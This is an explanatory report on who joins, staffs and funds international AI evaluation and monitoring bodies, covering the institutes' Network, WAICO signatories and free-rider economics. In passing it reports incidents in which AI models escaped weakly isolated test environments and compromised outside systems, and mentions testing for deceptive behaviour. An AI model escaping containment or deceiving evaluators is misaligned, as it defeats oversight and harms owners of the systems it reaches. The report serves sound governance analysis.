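# Who joins, staffs and pays for shared international AI evaluation and monitoring bodies

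## What are shared AI evaluation and monitoring bodies?

A shared AI evaluation or monitoring body is an organisation or standing network through which several states or organisations pool the work of testing advanced AI systems or watching how companies develop and use them. The idea is recent. Britain and the United States each announced a national institute for testing such systems, the first of their kind, at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. TIME reported that the two governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. Until then they had depended largely on what frontier developers (companies building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) chose to tell them.

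Other countries followed, and in November 2024 ten institutes and government offices formed a network. By the autumn of 2026, a group of political leaders, several hundred scientists and the head of Google DeepMind had each called for something stronger, and 29 states had signed a Chinese-led treaty on AI cooperation. Participation in all of these schemes is voluntary. They need participants to join, lend staff, pay, and let outsiders examine a valuable product, and most of those who could do so care what the findings are.

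### Evaluation, monitoring and verification

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In 2024, for example, technical experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, they tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make false claims about a text it was given. Evaluation requires people who can design test questions, run a model under controlled conditions and review its output. They need access to the model only during the test.

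Monitoring means continuing observation of AI development or use, such as incident reports, data-centre activity or developers' conduct. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an example on 13 October 2026. They want an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents involving AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), by the news agency Report. The analysts who run such a registry may never work directly with a model, but they need reports every year from companies that would often prefer not to file them.

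Verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping a specific commitment. The same scientists want developers to keep frontier models air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) at first. If a company promised to do so, an inspector who visited the site and checked its cabling and logs would be verifying the promise. This work requires auditors and engineers who know how people falsify records and who have a right to enter even if the company objects. Verification of frontier AI across borders has still only been proposed, though Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders could verify and audit.

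Skill at one evaluation or monitoring task does not carry over to another. For example, nobody can infer from a model's good test results in March whether its developer began training a larger model in April. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by 22 political leaders dated 21 September, separates the tasks but does not define them. The leaders asked companies to test models before release and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They proposed shared incident reporting to governments and regional organisations, and left verification to an institution that UN member states might one day create.

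### Four kinds of body

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions by function into seven models, from scientific consensus-building to the enforcement of restrictions. For questions about staff and money, it is more useful to sort the bodies by who employs the people doing the work and what authority those people hold, which gives four kinds.

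In a network of national institutes, each government employs and pays its own experts, who compare methods and sometimes test together. The existing case is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as first chair. It is not based on a treaty. In their joint mission statement, which Canada's industry department, ISED, published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members describe themselves as technical organisations. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they adopted the present name, which omits the word "safety", and the United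 Kingdom became coordinator. The British government explained the change, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, as a refocusing on the science of measurement. Of the four cases described here, the Network is the only one whose members have tested models together.

A scientific panel is a group of researchers who review evidence that others have produced and report what it supports. The UN General Assembly set the terms of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution of August 2025, and the panel's 40 members released their first assessment on 1 July 2026, as Finlay (2026) noted in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The members don't test models, so they depend on people who do. *International AI Institutions* cites a warning from Bak-Coleman and colleagues that researchers who study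 digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have rich public data. A panel can also do monitoring. In a 2023 proposal that the same review describes, Mulgan and colleagues took the UN's climate panel as their model and added a standardised incident database and a registry of important AI systems.

An intergovernmental organisation is founded by treaty and has its own council, secretariat and budget. The AI example is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its functions include training, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software, but not model testing, according to an article-by-article reading of the agreement by the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it. China was the first to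 ratify (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026), and Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

An inspectorate has inspectors with authority to check whether others are keeping their commitments. No international inspectorate for AI exists. The closest official proposal is the institution that the 22 leaders asked UN members to explore, which would be able to "enable verification", but it is a long way off. Their statement is not binding, and as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it creates no agency, testing regime or technical thresholds for intervention. Governments would still have to negotiate whether the institution would test models itself or rely on national institutes.

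### Joining and contributing

Membership lists are a poor guide to who does the work, because governments and companies choose whether to join and, after joining, how much to contribute.

Signing the Network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of May 2024, did not guarantee membership. Germany and Italy signed it and looked like potential members, but by September the United States had announced that Kenya would instead be the final member at that stage (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). Contributions are even more uneven. When the Network launched, its members announced funding for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound generated by AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's list of pledges includes three of the ten members: the United States, Australia and South Korea. The list covers only that research programme and would omit a member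 that lent evaluators or language expertise, so it cannot prove that the other seven gave nothing. It does show that members were not obliged to fund the programme.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has run a domestic consortium on AI measurement since 2024, with about 280 member organisations. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The case illustrates the same point more starkly, since outsiders cannot tell which members did anything.

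Founders can tie the two decisions together. NIST opens its consortium to organisations that can bring expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). These are in-kind contributions, meaning staff, equipment, computing power, premises or data given in place of money. Members of the Shanghai organisation will owe assessed contributions, which are annual payments under an agreed scale. Magliveras traces these to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union. The pledges at the Network's launch were voluntary contributions, meaning each giver chose the amount and purpose. When funding is voluntary, a member can use everyone else's results without paying towards them, which economists call free riding.

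### Roles and resources

A shared body's members make its decisions, its funders pay for it, and its host provides the headquarters or meeting place. The staff do the work, either as the body's own employees or on secondment, meaning that another employer lends them out, keeps their posts open and often continues to pay their salaries. The examined parties are the developers or states whose systems or conduct the staff look into.

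One actor may hold several of these roles at once. In November 2024 the United States was a member of the Network, chaired it, hosted its first meeting and helped fund its research agenda. The US institute was also one of the three leading the trial on Llama, a model made by an American company. None of this was hidden or improper, but the shared nationality is relevant to anyone weighing the trial's results.

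Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed that AI companies fund and help run a body that tests their frontier models before release. It would be an American standards body backed by the US government. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside industry representatives. TechCentral, in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, compared the plan to Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street with the industry's money under government oversight. Funding can also come from organisations outside a body. The Knight Foundation, an American charity, pledged $3 million to the Network's research agenda, more than twice what the Australian government agency promised for a year.

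A testing body needs skilled evaluators, money, computing power, secure premises and access to models. More of one does not make up very well for a shortage of another.

Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, which money can buy. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and at two bytes each they take up about 810 gigabytes of memory just to load. Skilled people are harder to get. For tests that bear on national security, the American government set up a taskforce in 2024 with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Much of what such experts know is secret, so their own government has to agree before they can help a foreign one. Smaller members can contribute expertise too. The Network's members agree that evaluations should cover different languages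 and cultures, since a safeguard that works in one may fail in another, and a Kenyan or Korean evaluator has knowledge of these that a bigger budget in London would not replace.

Evaluators need secure premises to keep their test questions from developers, because a model trained on the questions will get an inflated score. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that addresses this problem with a closed environment and blind datasets, as MeriTalk described in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Evaluators also need secure premises to contain the models they test. The October letter from the 400 scientists followed incidents in which AI models had escaped weakly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems.

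Access to models is the resource that a shared body is least able to provide for itself. The three institutes did not need Meta's permission to test Llama, because Meta had published it for anyone to download. But evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release (pre-deployment access), and the developer can refuse unless a law requires it to grant access.

### Where an interest can enter the work

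A participant with a stake in the outcome can influence an evaluation without falsifying anything, starting with the choice of what to test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for the Network, says members had not settled what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited. Any choice leaves something untested. When NIST renamed its consortium in May 2026, it also widened the group's purpose to include promoting the use of American AI technology. This gives the group a reason to prefer tests on which American systems do well, although no evidence has emerged that it has acted on it. Hassabis, who runs a company whose models his standards body would test, wants the body to look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deceptive behaviour. His list may well be the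 right one; the 400 scientists, who are not in his position, also put cyber risk first. A self-interested list would be hard to recognise, because it would leave out a test and there would be no record of a test that nobody ran.

A second way to influence an evaluation is to limit access to the system, which mostly developers can do. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". That phrase sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could share its model two days before launch and still comply. The 22 leaders asked for "sufficient" access but did not specify how much. The Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems, in which a model works with tools and other software, but they don't agree on how. Customers use these whole systems, so evaluators who get only the model may test something no customer will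 ever use.

Evaluators also have to judge the results. The institutes that tested Llama found that small differences in method could change the outcome, as could the techniques used to optimise a model. Evaluators can legitimately measure either the best performance they can get from a model or the performance to expect in ordinary use, and this choice has an especially large effect. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring figure on a dangerous capability could allow the model few attempts and no tools, while one who wanted an alarming figure could allow many attempts and provide tools, and both could defend the procedure. The Network's members recommend that evaluators fix their objective in advance, justify their choices, check transcripts and report uncertainty. These precautions are sensible, but they let outsiders catch a slanted judgement only if those outsiders can see the report.

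Governments can use decisions about publication to protect their own interests. Some secrecy is prudent, because a detailed account of how evaluators drew a dangerous ability out of a model could help others reproduce it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is withholding a report for this reason or to protect a national champion. The scientists who want an incident registry say that it should become public eventually, which leaves open who decides when. Standard report templates would reduce this discretion, but when the Network discussed them in San Diego, participants could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

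## Why would a government or company volunteer?

It is easy to benefit from a shared body without helping to pay for it. Anyone can read what it publishes, and if its evaluators find a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it before release, customers in every country get the safer model, whether or not their governments paid. Economists were studying this problem, known as free riding, long before anyone proposed testing AI.

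### The public-good problem

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have it. National defence is the usual example. He pointed out that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary payments, despite the patriotism it can call on. A citizen gets the same defence whether or not he pays, and his own payment is too small to make a noticeable difference. Everyone may agree that the good is worth having and still not pay for it, so states collect taxes.

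An international body can't tax its members as a state can, but it has far fewer of them, and Olson thought small groups behaved differently. If a good is worth more to one member than its full cost, that member gains even if it pays the whole bill, and somebody will probably provide the good. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but each would notice if another stopped paying, because its own costs would rise, and it might then stop too. A member who foresees this may keep paying, but Olson found no general way to predict whether it will. In a "latent" group, whether one member contributes makes no noticeable difference to the others, so nobody will provide the good without compulsion or a separate reward for contributors, which the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls a selective incentive.

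Even a "privileged" group, in which one member gains enough to pay for some of a shared good alone, gets too little of it. The member with the most to gain buys only as much as it wants for itself, and the others have no reason to buy more because they already have more than they would have bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries paid so much of the cost of the UN and NATO.

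In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) asked how many states would stay in a treaty that no court can enforce. He called an agreement stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. His example has ten identical countries with a shared pollution problem. Each country benefits from the ten countries' total cut in pollution, Q, but pays only for its own cut, q. Its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where w and c set the value and the cost of cutting.

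With the numbers in the FAO report, each of ten countries earns 3,800 if none of them cooperate. If three form an agreement, each member earns 4,600 and each outsider earns 6,200. A fourth country would see its earnings fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The three-country agreement raises the total for all ten from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

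The three stay together because members cut more when somebody joins and less when somebody leaves, so a country that leaves loses some of the others' cuts. In a large group that loss is too small to keep members in. The number three depends on the formula, and others gave anything from no members to all of them. Under every formula, an agreement among many countries could improve little on having none. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had reached a similarly gloomy result with a second model, in which countries deal with each other repeatedly.

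In some versions of the model, many countries did sign, but only where cooperation had little to add. A long membership list may therefore mean joining commits a state to very little. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible example. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice.

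### A worked example

In an invented example, ten states could share a testing body that costs 100 a year. Members split the cost equally, and the body publishes everything. Its findings are worth 30 a year to each state, or 300 in total, so the ten states as a group are better off with the body than without it.

| Members | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | An outsider's gain if findings are public | An outsider's gain if only members see them |
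|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | −3.3 | 30, until the body closes | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | no outsiders | no outsiders |

Three members can't sustain the body, because each would pay 33.3 for something worth 30. Four members can, and none of them will leave, because the remaining three would close the body and the leaver would lose its gain of 5. A fifth state would gain 10 by joining and paying 20, but it already gains 30 by staying out and paying nothing. Four members therefore meet both of Barrett's conditions. Ten members don't, because any one of them could raise its gain from 20 to 30 by leaving, and others would follow until four remained.

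The six free riders then collect 180 of the 200 in net benefit, and the four members share 20. Any four of the ten states could be the members, which allows 210 combinations, and every state would rather be a free rider. Having no body is also stable, because a state founding one alone would pay 100 for a benefit of 30.

Now suppose that the body shows its findings only to members. This makes them what economists call a club good, which many can use at once but whose owner can keep others out. An outsider now gets nothing, so the fifth state gains 10 by joining. Each later entrant lowers the cost for the other members, until all ten belong and each pays 10 for a net gain of 20. Nobody leaves, because a leaver would lose that 20. The first three to join would still lose money, so the founders need a rule that nobody pays until four have signed. Many treaties contain such a threshold, including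 the agreement for the Shanghai organisation.

Members could also penalise outsiders. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

Finally, suppose the findings are public again, but one state values them at 120 instead of 30. It pays the full 100 and gains 20, while the other nine get 30 each without paying. The group is privileged in Olson's sense, because the large state gets about 31% of the total value of 390 and the cost is only about 26% of it. But this state will fund only the work it wants. If it also gets 31% of the benefit from any extra testing, it stops adding to the budget when one more unit of spending would still bring the ten states 3.25 units in total. It might well leave out tests in languages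 that few of its own citizens speak.

Britain in 2023 was rather like this state. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that the government committed £100 million over two years to its national institute. This was a year before there was a network of institutes to share the work.

### Where the model fails for AI

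The example assumes that every state benefits from the findings. In practice, their value will differ widely between states and may be negative for some. A report that a country's leading AI company has built a dangerous model may harm that country more than the warning helps it. Olson noted that a public good for one country can be a "public bad" for another. He also showed that members acting on their own will pay for the right amount of a good only if each one's share of any extra cost equals its share of the extra benefit. An equal split doesn't meet that condition when states value the findings differently, and a state that expects to pay according to its benefit has a reason to understate that benefit.

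The example also treats all contributions as money. Contributions in kind are harder to compare, so free riding is harder to spot. One state could lend its best testing team and another a single junior analyst, and both could say they had contributed staff. When Olson's intermediate groups keep cooperating, it is because members notice who has stopped contributing.

The example is least realistic about access to models. It assumes that the findings are worth 30 to each state regardless of which states join. But if a state with frontier developers stays out and its companies refuse access, evaluators can test only the models they can download or buy. Suppose this cuts the value of the findings to 10 for each of the other nine states. Together they would get 90 from a body that costs 100, so it would not be worth the cost however they divided it.

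A developer state can also bargain better than Olson's large member, whose threats to cut back are not credible because it would suffer most. A developer state can test its own companies' models at home, so leaving a shared body would do it little harm and the other members a lot. It may ask for something in return for staying, such as more votes. There is a precedent at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

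Keeping findings within the club is also harder than the example suggests. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. If evaluators learned that an AI model could write such a program and members hid the warning from outsiders, the outsiders' machines would remain unprotected, and the attack could spread from them to members' machines. A shared body would do better to publish urgent warnings and reserve other benefits for members, such as training, test methods and early access to results. Some of these benefits run short as membership grows. Olson noted work by the economist James Buchanan showing that the best number of users for a shared good is often limited, and a training course can serve far fewer people than a written report.

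### What each participant stands to gain and lose

By joining, a state with frontier developers could get early warning about models built in other countries and influence the standards its companies will have to meet abroad. But it would also risk leaking secrets and losing freedom of action. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights (a trained model's parameters) and training processes. Roberts and colleagues trace states' reluctance to the belief that AI brings economic and military advantage. The United States has restricted chip exports to slow China's progress, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that those controls damaged the prospects for cooperation. Wasil and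 colleagues record that concerns about proprietary information also led the United States to reject a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons.

How much such a state gives up depends on what the body can do. Comparing test methods with other institutes reveals little. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a much stronger arrangement, a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. A government that signed it would share control over one of its most valuable industries. However, Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal between just China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Olson saw the best chances of cooperation in small groups like this, but so far the three have wanted different policies.

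Middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with diplomatic and technical weight, seem more likely to volunteer. Most have fewer frontier secrets to lose, and a shared body could get them warnings, and perhaps access to models, that they couldn't get alone. But they also depend on foreign suppliers, and Wilkinson and colleagues found that anxiety about access to frontier technology had made these governments less keen on strict rules. Some also have commercial interests of their own. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the European Union's requirements for the largest class of models. A middle power might well join a testing body and then avoid pressing a supplier for access.

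A state with little technical capacity would probably gain most from training and from tests in its own languages. Many such countries care more about getting computing power, data and infrastructure than about making rules, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Dues set by ability to pay would cost them little. Lending staff would be harder, since a ministry with three AI specialists that lends one out loses a third of its expertise. One reason to join anyway is to avoid a repeat of what followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, when institutions dominated by rich countries wrote much of the new rulebook and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say. A seat on a technical network wouldn't guarantee them much influence, but it would let them see draft standards while these could still change.

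Frontier developers face a problem that Olson described for ordinary firms. All the producers in an industry would gain if they each cut output and prices rose, but a firm that cuts alone loses sales while its rivals benefit from the higher price. Similarly, a developer that delays a release for outside testing is the only one delayed, while any gain in public trust goes partly to its competitors. It has much more reason to volunteer if they are tested too. Testing also means showing outsiders material that companies regard as proprietary, and a leak could help a rival or a thief.

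The law can give companies a reason to volunteer. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to meet duties in the AI Act. Following the code makes it easier to sell in Europe. A company may also volunteer in the hope of avoiding a stricter law, but that motive is less useful to a testing body because the company needs only enough scrutiny to satisfy legislators. Roberts and colleagues warn that companies have the least to gain from writing stringent protections.

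In principle, market access could be a stronger draw. A company would submit to one international test if ten countries accepted the result, but no such arrangement is on offer yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI, the British institute, as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not provide confident assurance that a system was safe, so regulators would have no dependable certificate to recognise.

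Non-profit evaluators might gain income and access to models, but might have to accept confidentiality terms and lose some independence. There is little direct evidence on how they weigh these benefits and drawbacks, but the digital rights group Access Now faced a related choice. In 2020 it resigned from the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies founded with academics and campaigners, after concluding that the partnership had failed to change the companies' attitudes. An evaluator would find it harder to leave, because it might lose access to the models it tests.

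An individual scientist is something like a member of Olson's latent group. One person's year of work will seldom make a visible difference to the safety of AI worldwide, so a body would have to offer a private return, such as pay, professional standing or data that researchers can't get elsewhere. Scientists also work for causes they believe in, and Olson admitted that his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic groups. About 400 scientists signed the October 2026 letter calling for an international body, but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than spending two years in a secure facility with limits on what one may publish.

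### Sharing benefits with members

Older inspection bodies have offered members something besides security. The IAEA supports peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supports peaceful uses of chemistry. Wasil and colleagues see this support as an incentive to take part, and suggest that AI agreements could also share safe and responsible applications. In the terms of the worked example, sharing such benefits adds a club good to a public one.

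Both organisations include nearly every country. In 2024 the IAEA had 178 members and the OPCW had 193. States had security reasons to join as well as the offer of help, so the membership totals don't show how much the help mattered. The help also didn't ensure that members followed the rules. Iran secretly invested in a nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

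A bigger concern is that benefit-sharing would mainly bring in states with little to inspect. Nuclear assistance appeals to countries that want reactors but lack expertise, and inspectors need to visit those countries. The frontier AI systems that most need examining are in the United States and China, which already have the technology and don't need training. The states that did join could contribute dues and language expertise, but not the models that most need examining. If the benefit were access to advanced AI, a private company would have to supply it.

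A developer state might be more willing to volunteer if it could see its rival's work in return. The American and Russian nuclear arms treaties relied on this kind of exchange. Each side let the other's inspectors in, and under the first treaty inspectors monitored certain sites continuously. The exchange depended on both sides continuing to agree to it. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

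### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, doubt that better inducements will be enough. They argue that the main players' interests differ so much that binding coordination is nearly impossible, and that rapid progress may have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. In the worked example, a disaster that raised the value of the findings from 30 to 110 would make each of the ten states willing to pay for the whole body by itself.

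Governments have accepted international rules and monitoring after past crises. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they agreed to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to new international rules on bank capital.

However, two of the paper's three detailed cases count against a simple version of the argument, that enough harm will lead governments to cooperate. WannaCry cost the British health service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the international result was minimal because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. COVID-19 caused more than 7 million recorded deaths, and governments still responded differently, from voluntary measures in Sweden to compulsory quarantine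 in China.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the financial reforms to three specific conditions: the crisis struck all the major economies together, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. It could hurt one country badly and leave its rivals unharmed, and the company that held the evidence might dispute the cause. A frightened government might also decide to keep its best models and evaluators to itself.

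The paper recommends preparing in advance, with draft treaties and with national institutes that have the money and legal authority to act in an emergency. According to the paper, crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Somebody therefore has to pay for a shared body before a disaster, when the temptation to leave it to others is still strong. Governments did this on a small scale in 2024, when the ten members of the International Network set it up without a disaster to prompt them, but its terms don't oblige anyone to open a model to inspection.

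## Which governments, companies and experts have joined, and who has stayed out?

Governments and companies can commit to overseeing advanced AI at three levels. The lightest is signing a statement, which creates no legal duty. The next is joining a body, whose members accept its rules and usually have yearly obligations to it. The heaviest is supplying people, money, computing power, or a model for outsiders to test. By December 2026 there were many signatures, but few governments had joined a body that tests anything, and firm promises of such resources were even rarer.

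### The Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry named only a handful of the signatories that day. Pakistan had already announced that it would take part, and a Brazilian official confirmed Brazil's participation to reporters, according to El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026).

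SESEC, an office through which European standards bodies follow Chinese policy, published the full list in August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list has 37 names because eight more states signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
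| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The 29 founding members match the regional counts that Reuters gave on the day of the signing, in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* includes Iran among the 29, but it also says Iran's ambassador signed on a Friday, and the founders signed on Thursday 16 July. The Chinese account in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) dates his signature to Friday 31 July, so Iran was almost certainly one of the eight countries that signed later.

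SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 states cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion people, so the figure is a poor measure of how many governments the plan attracted. No member of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, has signed. Neither has India, although it belongs to the BRICS group with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. Thailand isn't on the list either, though its prime minister was due to attend the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day.

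Governments that signed have mostly talked about technology and influence. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and a chance to shape international rules. He wanted a say in those rules and wanted to ensure that regulation did not slow innovation. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership showed its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Iran's ambassador spoke of fair access to AI. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told his Pakistani counterpart that the aim was to build capacity and let the Global South benefit equally, according to 吳 (2026), *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. These are public justifications, some from state media, and a government might have had other reasons,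 such as pleasing a large lender. But they fit the expectation that states with little technical capacity would join for training and access. None of these officials cited testing frontier models as a reason for joining.

The organisation's planned work doesn't include testing either. SESEC lists three priorities: training and joint research for developing countries, a platform that matches countries needing AI with those supplying it, and support for the UN's work on AI. A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council may also admit non-member states as observers, so a cautious government could follow the organisation's work without joining.

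Most of the 37 states have not formally joined yet. SESEC calls them members, but signing a treaty of this kind only signals an intention to join. Each state must then ratify or accept the agreement, as China and the Russian government have done. In August the organisation was still settling its leadership. China is hosting the headquarters, and SESEC notes that most of the states involved have limited technological capabilities. If the organisation took up evaluation, nearly all the skilled evaluators and all the frontier models would come from China.

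### Three predictions about its members

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, made three predictions about the membership in June 2026, a month before anyone signed. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They compared 15 international AI bodies and documents, scoring how open each was to new members and what each emphasised. For the emphasis they used an index:

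orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much weight the founding text gives that principle. The planned Shanghai organisation scored +2, the European Union's AI Act −2, and the Network of national institutes −1. The paper concluded that no existing organisation was open to every state, had no test of values, and also built its agenda around development.

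The scores are the authors' own judgements, and nobody has yet checked whether other readers would assign the same ones. The supposed gap in the field also depends on where the dividing line is set. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to every state and scored +1, only half a point below the 2023 Chinese declaration that the authors put on the other side of the gap. The predictions are more useful than the map because readers can check them against the signatory list.

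The authors correctly expected members to be mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. None of the 37 is in the OECD, and only Kenya also belongs to the Network. A few signatories are well off, notably Brunei and Oman, but they don't regularly take part in Western AI groups. The prediction was not very daring, though. The authors acknowledge that they based it on reports already circulating about which regions China had invited.

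They also expected the founding agreement to set no political or values-based condition for members, and this seems to be right too. SESEC reports that any state can join, and Tehran Times describes participation as free of conditions tied to political systems or values. Members sign up to the purposes of the UN Charter and to respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". The last is a principle of the organisation rather than a test for applicants, though some governments would regard it as a political value.

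The rules differ at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a partnership within the OECD that 15 founders, mostly advanced economies, launched in 2020. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* requires a new member to adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts who know the subject, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus, so one objection can keep an applicant out. In a summary of their February 2026 meeting, the co-chairs of GPAI (2026) called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so existing members evidently apply the human rights condition somewhat flexibly. The two bodies' rules may differ less in practice than on paper.

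The remaining prediction was that few states would belong to both the Shanghai organisation and GPAI, which has 46 member countries and the European Union. Three GPAI countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, were among the 29 founding signatories in Shanghai, and none of the eight later signatories belongs to GPAI. Guey and colleagues did not say how many would count as few, but one way to judge is to compare the overlap with chance. GPAI's member countries make up about 24% of the UN's 193 states, so 29 states picked at random would include about seven of them, and 37 would include about nine. The actual overlap of three is clearly lower, so the prediction holds.

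The paper's explanation for the low overlap, that states would sort themselves onto "opposite sides of the field", is less secure. It implies that belonging to one body makes a state less likely to want the other. But 38 of GPAI's 46 countries are OECD members, and no OECD member signed in Shanghai, so the low overlap mostly repeats the finding that rich countries stayed away. Three of the eight GPAI countries outside the OECD signed (38%), compared with 34 of the 147 other UN members outside the OECD (23%). Eight countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these figures don't suggest that GPAI membership discourages developing countries from signing.

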